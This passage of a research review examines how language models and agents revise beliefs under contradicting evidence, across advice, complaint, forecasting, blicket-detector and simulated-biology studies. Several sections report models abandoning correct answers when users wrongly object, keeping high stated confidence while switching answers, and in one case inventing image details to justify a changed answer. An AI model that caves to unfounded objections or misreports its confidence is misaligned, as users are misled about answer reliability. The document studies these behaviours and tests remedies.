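| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.4% | 25.6% | 11.6% | 20.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 15.7% | 19.5% | 7.7% | 20.9% |

The researchers had about 20 people try each task and used the 80th percentile of their scores, rather than the average, to represent someone who was making an effort. This gave a human score of 90.2%. A low score doesn't prove that a model has the wrong rules. An agent with access to each environment's true program also scored well below the human figure, because it still had to search for plans and deal with chance.

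Opus 4.6 improved greatly on hidden cells and planning but did slightly worse than o3 at detecting changes. An average near 20% on that task could come from a few exact answers or from many very late ones. Anthropic has since released several stronger models, and newer models have nearly solved the ARC-AGI-3 games. These scores may therefore be weak evidence about the best agents of December 2026.

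People and models also explored differently. Resets and waiting each made up about an eighth of the distinct actions people tried, but together they made up less than 7% for each of the five original models. After a reset, people tended to repeat nearly the same actions, as one would to test a single change. The models did this much less.

Warrier and colleagues report that models often failed to update their beliefs. Even when a model recognized that the recording in the hidden-cells task contradicted its rules, it tended to keep using them. The researchers do not count how often this happened, and they illustrate it with one set of notes by Claude 4 Sonnet.

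While exploring, Claude saw a blue cell move after each key press and concluded that the left key moved it right and the other arrow keys moved it left. It also tested whether anything moved by itself and noted that nothing did. In the recording, the cell moved when nobody had pressed anything. Claude noted this "automatic downward movement" but never withdrew its rule about the keys. Over the next few frames, it described the movement as an oscillation, then as steadily upward, then as linked to earlier clicks, although it had decided that clicks did nothing. The environment is partly random, so the cell may have been moving at random.

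In these notes, Claude kept adding patterns to fit the latest frames but never rebuilt its account of why the cell moved. This is closer to accumulating exceptions than to sticking to its old rules. The change-detection task cannot show whether an agent would do better at rebuilding its account, because the task ends when the agent reports the change, before it has to act on a new rule.

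## Chat models told that they are wrong

The agents in AutumnBench had to notice for themselves that a rule had failed, but in everyday use a person usually points out the error. A chat model answers a question, the user says the answer is wrong, and the model answers again. The model's weights don't change between the two answers, so apart from chance, the second can differ from the first only because the context now includes the first answer and the objection.

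Researchers can record how confident a chat model is in its answer, delete the answer from the conversation, and ask again. The model then has no memory of having answered, a condition that would be impossible to create with people.

### How far advice should move an answer

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment run mainly on Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model. Each question named a city and gave two possible latitudes, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. After the model chose one, a second message told it that another language model, the adviser, had chosen the same option or the opposite one. The message also stated the adviser's accuracy, between 50% and 100%. A neutral version withheld the adviser's choice. The adviser did not exist, so the researchers could set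 its answer and accuracy. In half the conditions the model could see its own first answer, and in the other half "xx" replaced it.

The researchers calculated the model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to "a" and "b", which they had rescaled to match how often it was right on other questions.

An adviser who gives no reasons offers nothing from which to build a better model of geography. The sensible response is a confidence revision, and Bayes' rule gives its size. If p is the model's confidence in its first answer and r is the adviser's accuracy, then after the adviser disagrees, the model's confidence in that answer should be

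p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r]

Suppose the model is 80% confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. The formula gives 0.24/0.38, or 0.63, so the model should lower its confidence by 0.17 and keep its answer. When Gemma could not see its first answer, its updates after opposing advice were on average 2.58 times the ideal size. In this example, an update that large would lower the model's confidence to 0.37, and it would switch answers. After supporting advice, Gemma's updates were only 1.10 times the ideal size.

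An ideal observer switches only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. Gemma switched far more readily, as the table shows for trials in which its first answer was hidden.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | An ideal observer switches below this confidence | Gemma usually switched below this confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

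An adviser with 50% accuracy is guessing, so its disagreement should have no effect. The formula assumes that the adviser's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, although the message said that both had learned from the same data. But even if their mistakes overlapped, a model that is more likely to be right than its adviser should keep its answer.

When Gemma could see its first answer, a second, opposite bias made it more likely to keep that answer. Opposing advice changed its answer 39% of the time, compared with 85% when the answer was hidden. If the message withheld the adviser's choice, Gemma never changed a visible answer, and its confidence ended up 0.21 above the ideal. After correcting for this boost, the researchers found that opposing advice still had twice the effect it should have.

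An ordinary chat is most like the condition with a visible answer and opposing advice. In that condition, the two biases nearly cancelled out, and Gemma's final confidence was on average only 0.09 too high. Someone who checked only that average would conclude that the model updates fairly well.

The effect of showing the first answer depended on whose it was. When the message attributed the answer to another model, showing it made no significant difference. Gemma also did not simply copy the answer it saw. When asked to pick the even number from a pair, an easy task, it changed its own correct answers 8.8% of the time, but changed wrong answers that the researchers had substituted for them 74.5% of the time.

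A larger Gemma model and GPT-4o showed both biases. OpenAI's o1-preview also stuck to visible answers, but the researchers could not obtain the probabilities needed to test its updates. A small DeepSeek model ignored the advice. In the later version, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Kumaran, Fleming, Markeeva and others report that both biases occur in reasoning tasks as well as factual questions.

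### Complaints without reasons

Real complaints rarely come with a stated accuracy. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, Bui (2026) had five Gemini models judge whether changes to a program met each of several requirements. A simulated user then complained without naming a failing test. The complaint did not help the models find mistakes, as their confidence that a requirement was met fell about as much when the code met it as when it did not. The strongest models lost more confidence when the code met the requirement.

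As a remedy, Bui has the model write a private checklist before it reads the reply. The checklist records the model's main claims, how it checked them and how confident it is. The model must then keep claims it was confident about unless the reply gives specific grounds for checking them again. In the code reviews, models reversed 12.2% of their correct judgments after a mistaken complaint, and this method cut that share to 0.02%.

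Bui tested whether timing mattered using 20 reports and calculations, of which 15 were sound and 5 were flawed. The simulated user complained wrongly about the sound drafts and correctly about the flawed ones. The table combines the results for all five models.

| Method | Sound drafts spoiled | Flawed drafts fixed |
|---|---|---|
| No checklist | 54.7% | 24 of 25 |
| Checklist written after the complaint | 45.3% | 24 of 25 |
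| Checklist written before the complaint | 12.0% | 23 of 25 |

The drafts were the same in each case, so a model that had already read the complaint seems to have assessed them differently. The high number of fixes also suggests that the early checklist did more than make models resist changes. When Bui only told models to stand firm, they rejected more false hints but also more valid ones.

An early checklist can also preserve a mistake. In a test on financial questions, smaller models that began with a wrong calculation tended to keep it after being given a helpful hint, and their accuracy fell.

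### Answers that change while confidence stays put

Confidence can mean the probability a model assigns to an answer or the number it writes when asked how sure it is. *Geometric Parrots* (Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues, 2026) studies the second kind in models that read images. The questions are about generated pictures, such as stacks of blocks or sets of gears, and a program computes each correct answer.

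In one experiment, researchers contradicted ten models with messages such as "Actually the answer is" followed by a wrong answer. They also asked for a final answer without challenging the model, and subtracted the changes that occurred in that case. The challenges made models abandon between 6.2% and 72.8% of their correct answers, a far wider range than the models' accuracy would suggest. The planted beliefs described in an earlier section usually withstood challenges better than many of these correct answers did.

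In another experiment, each model saw three identical replies, presented as coming from other models, that contradicted its answer. GPT-5.6 Luna abandoned correct answers 61.3 percentage points more often than without the replies, yet its average reported confidence rose from 0.917 to 0.951. Average confidence changed by at most 0.079 for all ten models in every condition, including one that used real answers from other models.

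This doesn't conflict with the large updates that Kumaran and colleagues found. They tracked confidence in the first answer, whereas Jawaid and colleagues recorded confidence in the model's latest answer. If a model goes from 95% sure of one answer to 95% sure of another, its reported confidence stays the same even though its confidence in the first answer has fallen sharply. The averages also combine changed and unchanged answers, so rises and falls in confidence could cancel out. Still, the reported number alone would give a user little warning that the model had just changed its answer.

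### Actions that change while reported beliefs stay put

An agent's actions can also change without a matching change in what it reports about its surroundings. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, a small grid in which it had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a move, to see which one it preferred at that point. In separate runs from the same points, they asked it about the state of the grid.

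The model's preferred move changed 682 times at points where the researchers also had its reports on six facts about the current state. At least one of the six reports changed between right and wrong in only 14 of these cases. In 161 cases the model switched from a best move to a worse one, and in 66 of those all six reports stayed correct. In three other examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the way but still walked into it.

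Nobody had contradicted the model, so these changes came from its own reasoning. Many may be reasonable, since a person can change route after thinking further ahead without learning anything new about where the walls are. The reports slightly improved predictions of when the model was about to switch to a worse move. But a correct description of the grid is poor evidence that the model will take it into account in its next move.

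Adding text to the context had a much stronger effect. Okcu and colleagues inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning saying that its second-choice move was correct. The model always switched to that move if it had given its original move a probability below 0.7, and switched 62.5% of the time if that probability was 0.95 or more. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases.

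### Evidence that confidence affects behavior

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, found that models use their confidence to decide whether to answer, rather than only reporting it. They asked models questions with four possible answers and recorded their confidence, then repeated the questions with a fifth option, not answering. Confidence in the first round predicted when models would decline to answer in the second much better than question difficulty did. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or decline when its confidence was about 77%.

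To test whether confidence caused the choice, the researchers changed the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B. They averaged its activity on questions where it strongly preferred answering to declining, then subtracted the average for questions where that preference was weak. As the model read new questions, they added this difference to its activity or subtracted it. At one extreme of this adjustment, Gemma declined 66.5% of the questions, and at the other, 7.0%.

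The researchers attribute 67% of this effect to a shift in confidence from declining to the real answers, and 26% to a change in how the model turned a given confidence into a decision. These two parts are not fully separated, because the activity difference came from trials that the researchers had sorted partly by how much probability the model gave to declining, so it was likely to affect that choice directly. The first-round confidence avoids this problem because declining was not yet an option, but it provides only correlational evidence.

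Together, the two kinds of evidence make a good case that an internal state related to confidence affects whether a model answers. Reported confidence carried some of the same information. In all four models tested, it predicted whether the model would decline to answer, even after the researchers controlled for the answer probabilities. These results don't show that the confidence a model reports after a challenge will reflect how much its answer has changed.

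### Repeating a call that has just failed

Agents often receive contradicting evidence as an error message. When an agent makes a mistake in a *call* (an instruction to use a tool), its software usually adds the failed call and the error message to the context and lets the model try again. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested whether this helps six small language models, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters.

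Gumaan made the failing calls by altering correct ones, for example by removing a required argument. Before seeing such a call fail, none of the six models would have written it as its most likely next call. Afterwards, they repeated it exactly in 19% of cases on average. The rate was 43%, 41% and 27% for three of the models, 3% for another, and zero for the other two, though these two also gave the failed call a higher probability than before.

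Most of the harm came from having the failed call in the context, where the model could copy it, rather than from misunderstanding the error messages. Gumaan tested this by replacing each error with a neutral acknowledgement that did not reveal whether the call had worked, and still found 83% of the original effect. In a second test, on repairing programs, the error messages pushed models slightly away from the faulty code, but the tendency to copy it was much stronger.

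This explains why some obvious remedies failed. Telling the models not to repeat a failed call barely changed how likely they were to repeat it. Deleting the failed attempt made exact repeats 2.6 times as common, because it returned the model to the context that had produced the mistake. Replacing the call with a short description of what had gone wrong almost eliminated exact repeats.

The effect was weaker in larger models within a family. Gumaan's trend line would reach zero at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time put that point between 20 and 79 billion. The results are therefore weak evidence about the much larger models that people usually chat with.

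### Forecasts that stay near their starting point

Models that give in to a complaint can still be slow to respond to news. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) replayed the news from January to March 2026 to agents whose training data ended earlier. The agents had 330 questions about coming events, and each simulated day they could search the new articles and revise the probabilities they had given to possible outcomes. On each question, an agent scored 1 for putting all its probability on the right outcome, 0 for making no prediction, and −1 for putting it all on a wrong outcome.

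In one experiment, every agent started with the forecasts of the weakest agent, Qwen3.6 Plus. The agents had three months of news to improve these forecasts, and as events unfolded, the software showed them that their forecasts were scoring below zero. No agent had reached zero by the end, including those that scored above zero when they started from their own forecasts. GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro improved by similar amounts, while Qwen barely improved.

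A second experiment compared two ways of getting forecasts from GPT 5.5. When the model updated its forecasts over the three months, its top choice was right for 24.8% of the questions. When the researchers asked it each question from scratch, one day before the answer became known, its top choice was right for 31.2%. It had access to the same news both times, but it had old forecasts to revise only in the first case.

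Besides attachment to old forecasts, another possible explanation is that the fresh questions made GPT 5.5 consider each event separately, whereas an agent managing 330 forecasts may never return to some of them. But Goel and colleagues also saw agents treat reasons and lessons from their own notes as established facts, which led to overconfident mistakes. This resembles Gemma's attachment to its visible answers.

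Overall, though, agents did worse when they could not save notes, partly because they overreacted when a search returned weak or outdated evidence. GPT 5.5 was also not slow on every question. Its forecasts for Nepal's next prime minister closely followed a betting market, with only a slight lag.

Complaints and news may have different effects because of how the evidence arrives. A user who complains is objecting to a particular answer and expects a reply. A news article doesn't mention the forecast it contradicts, so the agent has to find the article, connect it to the question and decide to change the forecast.

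### What would count as structural revision in a conversation

Even with fixed weights, a model can make a structural revision by changing the procedure it uses for the rest of a conversation. It might follow a rule it has just read or switch to another one it already knows. A tester can only detect this by asking about new cases.

Suppose a user asks when an order placed on Thursday will arrive if delivery takes three days. The model answers, "Sunday." The user replies, "No, it arrives on Tuesday," and the model answers, "You're right, Tuesday." The shop counts only working days, but the user hasn't said so. The table shows what the model might answer next, depending on what it inferred from the correction.

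| Order placed on | Changed only the Thursday answer | Adds two days to every order | Counts working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday | Tuesday | Tuesday | Tuesday |
| Friday | Monday | Wednesday | Wednesday |
| Monday | Thursday | Saturday | Thursday |

"You're right" is consistent with all three columns. Asking about Thursday again would not distinguish them, and asking about only Friday or only Monday would not be enough. Kumaran and colleagues, in their experiments on advice, and Jawaid and colleagues, in theirs on challenges, asked each model the same question again, so they measured whether its answer changed but not whether it had adopted a new rule.

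A model's explanation is not enough either. In one of Jawaid and colleagues' examples, a model gave up a correct answer after three identical replies contradicted it, then justified its new answer by describing three neighboring holes that were not in the picture. It reported a confidence of 0.99 both before and after the change.

A tester would also need two controls. The first is a false correction in a separate conversation, since a model that accepts any correction will accept the true ones too. The second is a request for a final answer without any correction. When Jawaid and colleagues ran the second control in their experiment with three replies, GPT-5.6 Sol abandoned 12.8% of its correct answers without having seen any of the replies.

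## Agents facing a rule that changes without notice

A user who complains to a chat model at least shows it which answer is in dispute, but an agent that has learned a rule from its own experiments may get only an unexpected result after the rule has worked several times. AutumnBench ends before the agent has to learn the new rule, but researchers have tested this learning with a machine from child psychology.

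### The blicket detector

The *blicket detector* is a box that lights up when someone puts certain objects on it. The psychologists Alison Gopnik and David Sobel introduced it in 2000 to study how children learn about causes. Experimenters call the objects that light it up "blickets", a made-up word.

A child has to find out which objects are blickets and what kind of rule the machine follows. The machine lights up for a single blicket under an "any one" rule, but only when two blickets are on it under a "both together" rule. A belief about the kind of rule is an *overhypothesis*, like the belief that marbles in the same bag tend to match.

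A person whose overhypothesis is an "any one" rule may test each object separately, see the machine stay dark every time, and wrongly conclude that there are no blickets. *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (Kosoy, Liu and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier studies that found children better than adults at learning "both together" rules. In its own study, 85 children aged four and five used an online version of the machine. On average, they made it light up within 25 seconds, then kept experimenting for more than two minutes.

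### A rule that works and then stops

In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (April 2026), Alderete, Benthall and colleagues gave agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 a harder version of the task. It uses five objects, A to E, and at first the machine lights up when A and B are both on it. After the agent has lit it a set number of times, such as three, the rule changes without notice. In the easy version, C alone now lights the machine. In the hard version, C, D and E must all be on it, and A and B no longer matter.

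The agent has up to 75 actions before it must name the blickets and the kind of rule. Its instructions describe the two kinds of rule but don't mention that the rule might change. The researchers compared three agents:

- **Bare model:** It receives only the instructions.
- **Procedure:** It also receives a plan with four stages, which are testing single objects, testing combinations, weighing the evidence and verifying an answer. It can return to an earlier stage.
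- **Procedure and monitors:** A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, also reads the agent's recent steps and scores from 0 to 10 how well they fit each of four descriptions. One description is of a rule that worked consistently and then stopped working. If the score for that reaches 6, the software adds a stage for investigating the change and tells the agent that the rule appears to have changed.

The other three monitors check whether the machine has never lit up, whether the order in which objects are placed on it affects the result, and whether results vary by chance. The table shows each agent's results over 50 runs of the hard version.

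| Outcome | Bare model | Procedure | Procedure and monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered before the rule changed (always right) | 13 | 3 | 4 |
| Rule changed, but the machine never lit up under the new rule (always wrong) | 7 | 14 | 3 |
| Machine lit up under the new rule, right answer | 22 | 31 | 41 |
| Machine lit up under the new rule, wrong or no answer | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| **Right in all runs** | 70% | 68% | 90% |
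| **Right when the machine had lit up under the new rule** | 73.3% | 93.9% | 95.3% |

The agent with only a procedure had the lowest raw accuracy, although it did far better than the bare model once it had seen the new rule work. The bare model got 13 of its correct answers by stopping before anything changed. The procedure made the agent explore enough to trigger the change in 47 runs, but in 14 of those it then gave the old answer, "A and B". An agent that stops at that point cannot be right. The bare model did so in 14% of its runs, the agent with the procedure in 28% and the agent with the monitors in 6%.

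The monitors therefore helped mainly by keeping agents out of the trap. The difference between 93.9% and 95.3% could easily be chance. Across all runs in which the rule changed, including the trapped ones, the three agents were right 59%, 66% and 89% of the time. That may be the fairest single comparison, since the user gets a wrong answer whether an agent stops checking too early or reasons badly.

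Alderete and colleagues chose this way of dividing the runs only after seeing some early results. They say the trapped agents answered before any evidence of the change appeared, but they define trapped agents only by how often the machine lit up. An agent that tried A and B again, saw the machine stay dark and still answered "A and B" would therefore count as trapped. The rule-change monitor can react only to a failure the agent has already seen, so its success suggests that some trapped agents without monitors had also seen a failure and dismissed it.

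### What the wrong answers resemble

No agent that had made the machine light up under the new rule went back to "A and B". The bare model made eight errors after that point, and each time it named all five objects.

An agent that had only lost confidence would still have answered "A and B". The bare model instead adopted a different rule, which fits the fact that the machine lights up when every object is on it. This looks most like an unfinished structural revision. The agent could have finished it by removing the objects one at a time, because if the machine stays lit without A, A isn't needed.

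The five-object answer also contains the old one, so the model may have kept treating A and B as necessary and added the rest. The final answers don't show whether this happened, because the agent has to name one set of objects and one kind of rule and can't report doubt or an exception.

In the easy version, the bare model was right in 79 of the 81 runs in which the machine lit up under the new rule. It coped with a changed rule without anyone suggesting that rules can change, which counts against Alderete and colleagues' view of their monitors as a way to add possibilities that an agent could not otherwise represent. They also call the rule-change monitor necessary for adapting, because it fired before all 132 of the monitored agent's successful adaptations. But the other two agents adapted without it, so at most it was necessary for the monitored agent.

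### One failure, several explanations

In another condition, the rule stays the same but the right pair of objects works only 70% of the time. All three agents gave the right answer in 73% to 77% of runs. The monitor for chance results fired in 77% of the monitored agent's runs and added a stage for repeating tests, but that agent did no better than the others. An agent that knows a machine is noisy still can't tell whether a dark machine holds the wrong objects or the right ones on a failed try.

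At first, a noisy machine and a changed rule can look identical, because in both cases A and B work a few times and then fail. The agent should keep its rule and lower its confidence to about 0.7 if the machine is noisy, but it needs a new model if the rule has changed.

Suppose an agent considers two kinds of machine equally likely. One is noisy and works on 70% of correct tries. The other never fails by chance, but its rule has a 5% probability of changing permanently before each try, after which A and B no longer work. If A and B work three times and then fail once, the probability of this record is 0.7³ × 0.3 = 0.103 for the noisy machine and 0.95³ × 0.05 = 0.043 for the changeable one. Each further failure multiplies the first figure by 0.3 and leaves the second unchanged.

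| Failures in a row after three successes | Odds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 to 1 for noise |
| 2 | 1.4 to 1 for a new rule |
| 3 | 4.6 to 1 for a new rule |
| 4 | 15 to 1 for a new rule |

These odds depend on how often the agent expects rules to change. If the probability of a change before each try were 1 in 1,000, it would take five failures in a row to favor a new rule. The easiest useful test is to try A and B again, because a single success would rule out a permanent change. An agent that refuses to accept the failure would also retry, so an observer can't tell from one retry which kind of agent it is.

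A third explanation is that the agent has missed a variable, such as order. Alderete and colleagues also tested a machine that lights up only if A goes on before B, so the same pair can work once and fail the next time. The bare model solved 20% of these runs and the monitored agent solved 30%, a difference that could be due to chance.

### How far the results extend

Alderete and colleagues all work at Amigo AI, a company that builds agents with this architecture. They revised the agents and the tests together over more than ten rounds, so the agents may do better on this task than on others. They also wrote the monitors in advance, and one monitor describes exactly the kind of change that occurs in the experiment. The monitored agent therefore selects from prepared possibilities, as they acknowledge. They propose testing whether an agent that has met several rule changes learns to expect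 another when the objects are new, which would mean it had learned the overhypothesis for itself. Hierarchical Bayesian learners learn overhypotheses in this way when their designers have allowed for it.

All the agents used models from Anthropic. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026) describes tests of six models from several companies on a similar machine, but that machine's rules stay fixed. The best evidence about other models comes from software tasks. In *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026), Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues took tasks agents could already do and changed something the usual solution relies on, for instance by making a folder read-only. Each task remained solvable, and nobody told the agents about the change. On one set of tasks, the average success rate of seven models fell from 84.1% to 53.4%.

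In these tasks, the change is in place from the start, so it contradicts an assumption the agent already had rather than a rule it has just confirmed. A judge based on GPT-5.5 read the traces to see how far each agent got.

| Model | Recognized the change | Diagnosed it | Revised its strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.6% | 78.5% | 77.5% |
| Grok-4.20 | 80.0% | 55.3% | 47.1% |

GPT-5.5 and Grok recognized the change about equally often, but Grok worked out what had changed and acted on it much less often. The comparison somewhat favors GPT-5.5, because the researchers kept only altered tasks that it had solved at least once. When the instructions described the change, the seven models recovered 71.7% of their lost performance on average. The rule-change monitor in the blicket experiment also tells the agent what has happened, so some of its benefit may come from that announcement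 rather than from the new stage in the procedure.

Training on altered tasks also helps. A small Qwen model trained on ordinary tasks solved 11.1% of the altered ones. When half of its training tasks were altered, it solved 27.6%, and its results on ordinary tasks stayed nearly the same.

### Children with keys that sometimes fail

In *Learning Mental Models From Unreliable Evidence*, Qin, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave 100 children aged 7 to 10 five minutes to open five locked boxes with 13 keys. A teacher in a video had told them to match the key's color to the box's, but this worked only for the red box. The true rule was that the number on the key matched the number of shapes on the box. For half of the children, the right key worked every time they tried it, but the rest had unreliable locks, which the right key opened only about 69% of the time on average.

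Sixty-six of the 100 children opened every box. When the children then chose keys for four new boxes on a screen, only 15 consistently chose by number, while 30 still chose by color and 28 by shape. So at least 51 children opened every box without showing that they had learned the rule. They could have remembered which key fitted which box, much as the oddities learner lists its failures one by one.

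Children often retried a key in the same box right after it failed, as one would expect if they blamed the lock. Qin and colleagues compared several computer models of the children's behavior. The best-fitting model could both treat evidence as unreliable and generate new rules along the way, and removing either ability made the fit much worse.

The researchers also had language models write rules for the boxes as short Python programs and revise them as results came in. In one run, GPT-5.2 worked out the number rule, and the right key then failed by chance. The model handled this noise well by keeping the rule, using it to open another box, and then returning to open the first.

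In another run, GPT-5.2's final program matched keys to boxes by number if the key had one and by color if it didn't. All the right keys have numbers, so this program opens every box. But it still applies the teacher's false color rule to keys without numbers, so it predicts that a blue key with a star on it will open the blue box.

The language models always began with the teacher's color rule, but 21 of the children ignored it on their first try. The models also kept to simple rules, and Qin and colleagues never saw one propose that the rule changes after ten attempts. But nothing in the box task suggested such a change, and Sonnet 4.5 did adapt when the blicket evidence required it.

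### Rules that can lose their standing

*EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, October 2026) describes an agent that stores what it learns as explicit rules outside the language model, whose weights stay fixed. Each rule links an action, under a given condition, to an expected result. In most of the experiments, a rule needs support from at least two separate attempts at a task, involving different objects or settings, before it can guide the agent's plans. The event that suggested the rule doesn't count as support.

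When a rule fails, the system first narrows it to the cases that the remaining evidence supports, which is close to adding an exception. If too little evidence remains, the system stops using the rule to plan but keeps its evidence, and the rule can recover. This resembles revising confidence, but with only two levels. If repeated failures leave no support, the system retires the rule, and the agent can look for a replacement.

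Wang and colleagues tested this in a small grid world where the agent has to unlock a door and pick up a box. The blue key opens the door in the first 20 episodes, and the green key opens it in the next 20. The red key matches the door's color but never works. Two harder versions add another unexpected requirement. The comparison agent uses the same language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, but cannot use learned rules.

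| Version | Comparison agent, before and after the switch | EvoBelief, before and after the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Key only | 48.3%, 50.0% | 83.3%, 78.3% |
| Box lifts only with the door shut and hands empty | 0%, 0% | 61.7%, 95.0% |
| Unlocked door needs a second push with empty hands | 1.7%, 0% | 78.3%, 81.7% |

EvoBelief scored higher after the switch than before it. The earlier scores include the episodes in which it was still learning, and the switch changed only the rule about the key, so what it had learned about lifting the box still held. The higher scores therefore don't mean that the change made the task easier.

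In one run, the agent used the blue-key rule in every plan up to episode 20, but the rule failed in episodes 21 and 22. After the second failure, the agent set aside the evidence from before the switch. An experiment in episode 26 confirmed the green-key rule, which the agent used in its remaining plans. This was a small structural revision, and the stored record shows when each step happened. But the new rule has the same form as the old one. It doesn't include the possibility that the working key can change, which would have helped the agent respond faster to another switch.

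This grid world has no randomness, so a few failures are strong evidence against a rule. By contrast, a correct rule about the 70% blicket machine would fail about six times in 20 tries, so a fixed count of failures could not show whether to keep it. Wang and colleagues note that noisy settings would need statistical tests. They also found that letting rules guide plans after a single supporting case made little difference to the agent's success, but waiting for more cases should matter least in a world without randomness.

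A failed prediction can also be misleading in an environment with no randomness. In a simulated plant laboratory, an early version of EvoBelief worked out which soil nutrients make seeds grow, then retired a correct rule because no plant had appeared. Growth also requires a seed in the soil, and the agent could not see whether there was one. The revised version counts a missing plant as evidence against a rule only after the agent has planted a seed and waited long enough. In 24 new trials, the early version would have counted 35 observations as failures that the revised version did not.

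## Agents that run scientific investigations

Each of EvoBelief's rules covers one action in a small grid world, but an agent that runs a scientific investigation has to explain a whole system. It does this by choosing experiments, reading the results and deciding what caused them. In the first studies of how such agents handle contradicting evidence, researchers read the agents' *traces*, the written records of their reasoning, actions and observations.

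### Labeling the steps of an investigation

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight scientific domains. Some tasks followed a known procedure, such as setting up a molecular simulation. Others required the agent to form and test hypotheses, for example to identify the metal ions in a solution by adding reagents to a limited sample. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then labeled the steps in a sample of traces as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgments, updates or commitments, and linked related steps.

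In 68% of these traces, the agent gathered a result and carried on without using it. In 71% it never updated a belief, and in 26% it revised a belief because a test had refuted it.

These are percentages of all the labeled traces, including any in which nothing contradicted the agent. An agent following a standard procedure may have no belief to revise, and agents ignored evidence most often in tasks with such a procedure (82% of traces, compared with 60% in tasks that required hypotheses). When evidence does refute a belief, agents may therefore revise it more than 26% of the time.

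The labels agreed with human experts' labels 95.7% of the time on 25 traces, but they cover only what the agents wrote down. The three models tested, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b, are also old. But later studies describe similar behavior. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) reports that agents left contradictory evidence unaddressed 60.8% of the time across 100 research tasks. *Into the Unknown* (2026), which examined 64 attempts at open research problems, describes agents that recognized a shortfall in their work and documented it instead of fixing it.

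A trace can show that an agent ignored a result, but it is hard to say why without knowing what the agent should have concluded from it. Researchers therefore need to test agents on systems they fully understand.

### Twenty genes and one hidden fault

For *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) at the company Relation Therapeutics built simulated organisms. Each has 20 genes that raise or lower one another's activity, three external signals and three measurable traits. The names are invented, so a model can't rely on prior knowledge of biology. One hidden fault makes the organism ill by pushing at least one trait outside its healthy range. The fault is either a gene stuck at high or low activity or a signal that is always on.

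The agent sees the traits but not the network. It has 31 experiments, enough to test every gene once with a few left over. In an experiment it can block genes, raise or lower their activity, or switch on signals. It then has to name the faulty component and say how it is failing. It must commit to this diagnosis before it can test a *rescue*, an intervention meant to return the traits to their healthy ranges. This prevents the agent from finding a rescue by chance and then adjusting its diagnosis to match.

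The table shows the results for 20 organisms of medium difficulty. The diagnosis score gives half credit for naming the right component but the wrong kind of fault.

| Agent | Diagnosis | Rescue |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 25% | 65% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 20% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 20% | 90% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 7.5% | 10% |
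| Simple program that blocks each gene once | 10% | 70% |
| No intervention | – | 15% |

An agent can rescue an organism without finding the fault because a change elsewhere can compensate for it. Suppose a stuck gene overactivates a second gene, which pushes a trait too high. Blocking the second gene returns the trait to normal, although the first gene is still stuck. The simple program's 70% score shows that a rescue requires little understanding. Doing nothing scores above zero because in three organisms the abnormal trait was so close to its healthy range that random noise could move it inside.

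### Whether the agents had the evidence they needed

Gogleva and colleagues knew each network, so they could simulate every possible fault and every available experiment, including those the agents never ran. They looked for other faults that would have caused the same initial symptoms as the true one. They call an experiment *discriminating* if its result would differ noticeably depending on which of these faults was present.

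For 53 of the 60 organisms, either only the correct diagnosis fitted the initial symptoms or the available experiments could rule out every alternative. Missing evidence therefore can't explain most of the wrong diagnoses. Running too few experiments can't explain them either, since a given model diagnosed no better in the sessions where it ran more.

In 43 organisms, experiments could rule out at least one alternative. Agents ran a discriminating experiment before their diagnosis in 91% of sessions with these organisms, and typically ran another 16 experiments afterwards. Yet they diagnosed the fault correctly in only 30% of those sessions.

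In one session, an agent suspected a gene called G008 and tested it in three ways. Each result was closer to the value expected from the true fault than to the value expected from a faulty G008, although none was decisive. The agent ran more experiments and still diagnosed G008. After committing to that diagnosis, it ran an experiment that should have read 0.79 if G008 were faulty, but the reading was 0.60. This was strong evidence against the diagnosis and came too late to change it, though the rescue still worked.

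A result counts as "discriminating" here if someone who already knew the network could use it to distinguish between explanations. An agent that doesn't know the network can get such a result and be unable to tell that it is decisive. Competing explanations also don't seem to have been the main difficulty. In the 14 organisms where only the true fault fitted the initial symptoms, agents were right 31% of the time, about the same as when other faults also fitted.

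Successful agents had usually pushed the faulty gene both up and down. The diagnosis was right in 71% of the 156 sessions where the agent did this, in 4% of the 156 where it tested the true cause in only one direction, and in none of the 108 where it never tested it. Testing both directions might help because a gene stuck at high activity should barely respond when the agent tries to raise it further. But an agent that already suspects the right gene is more likely to test it thoroughly. The comparison is also uneven because agents can switch signals on but not off, so sessions where a signal was at fault can't be in the first group.

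### Where revision breaks down

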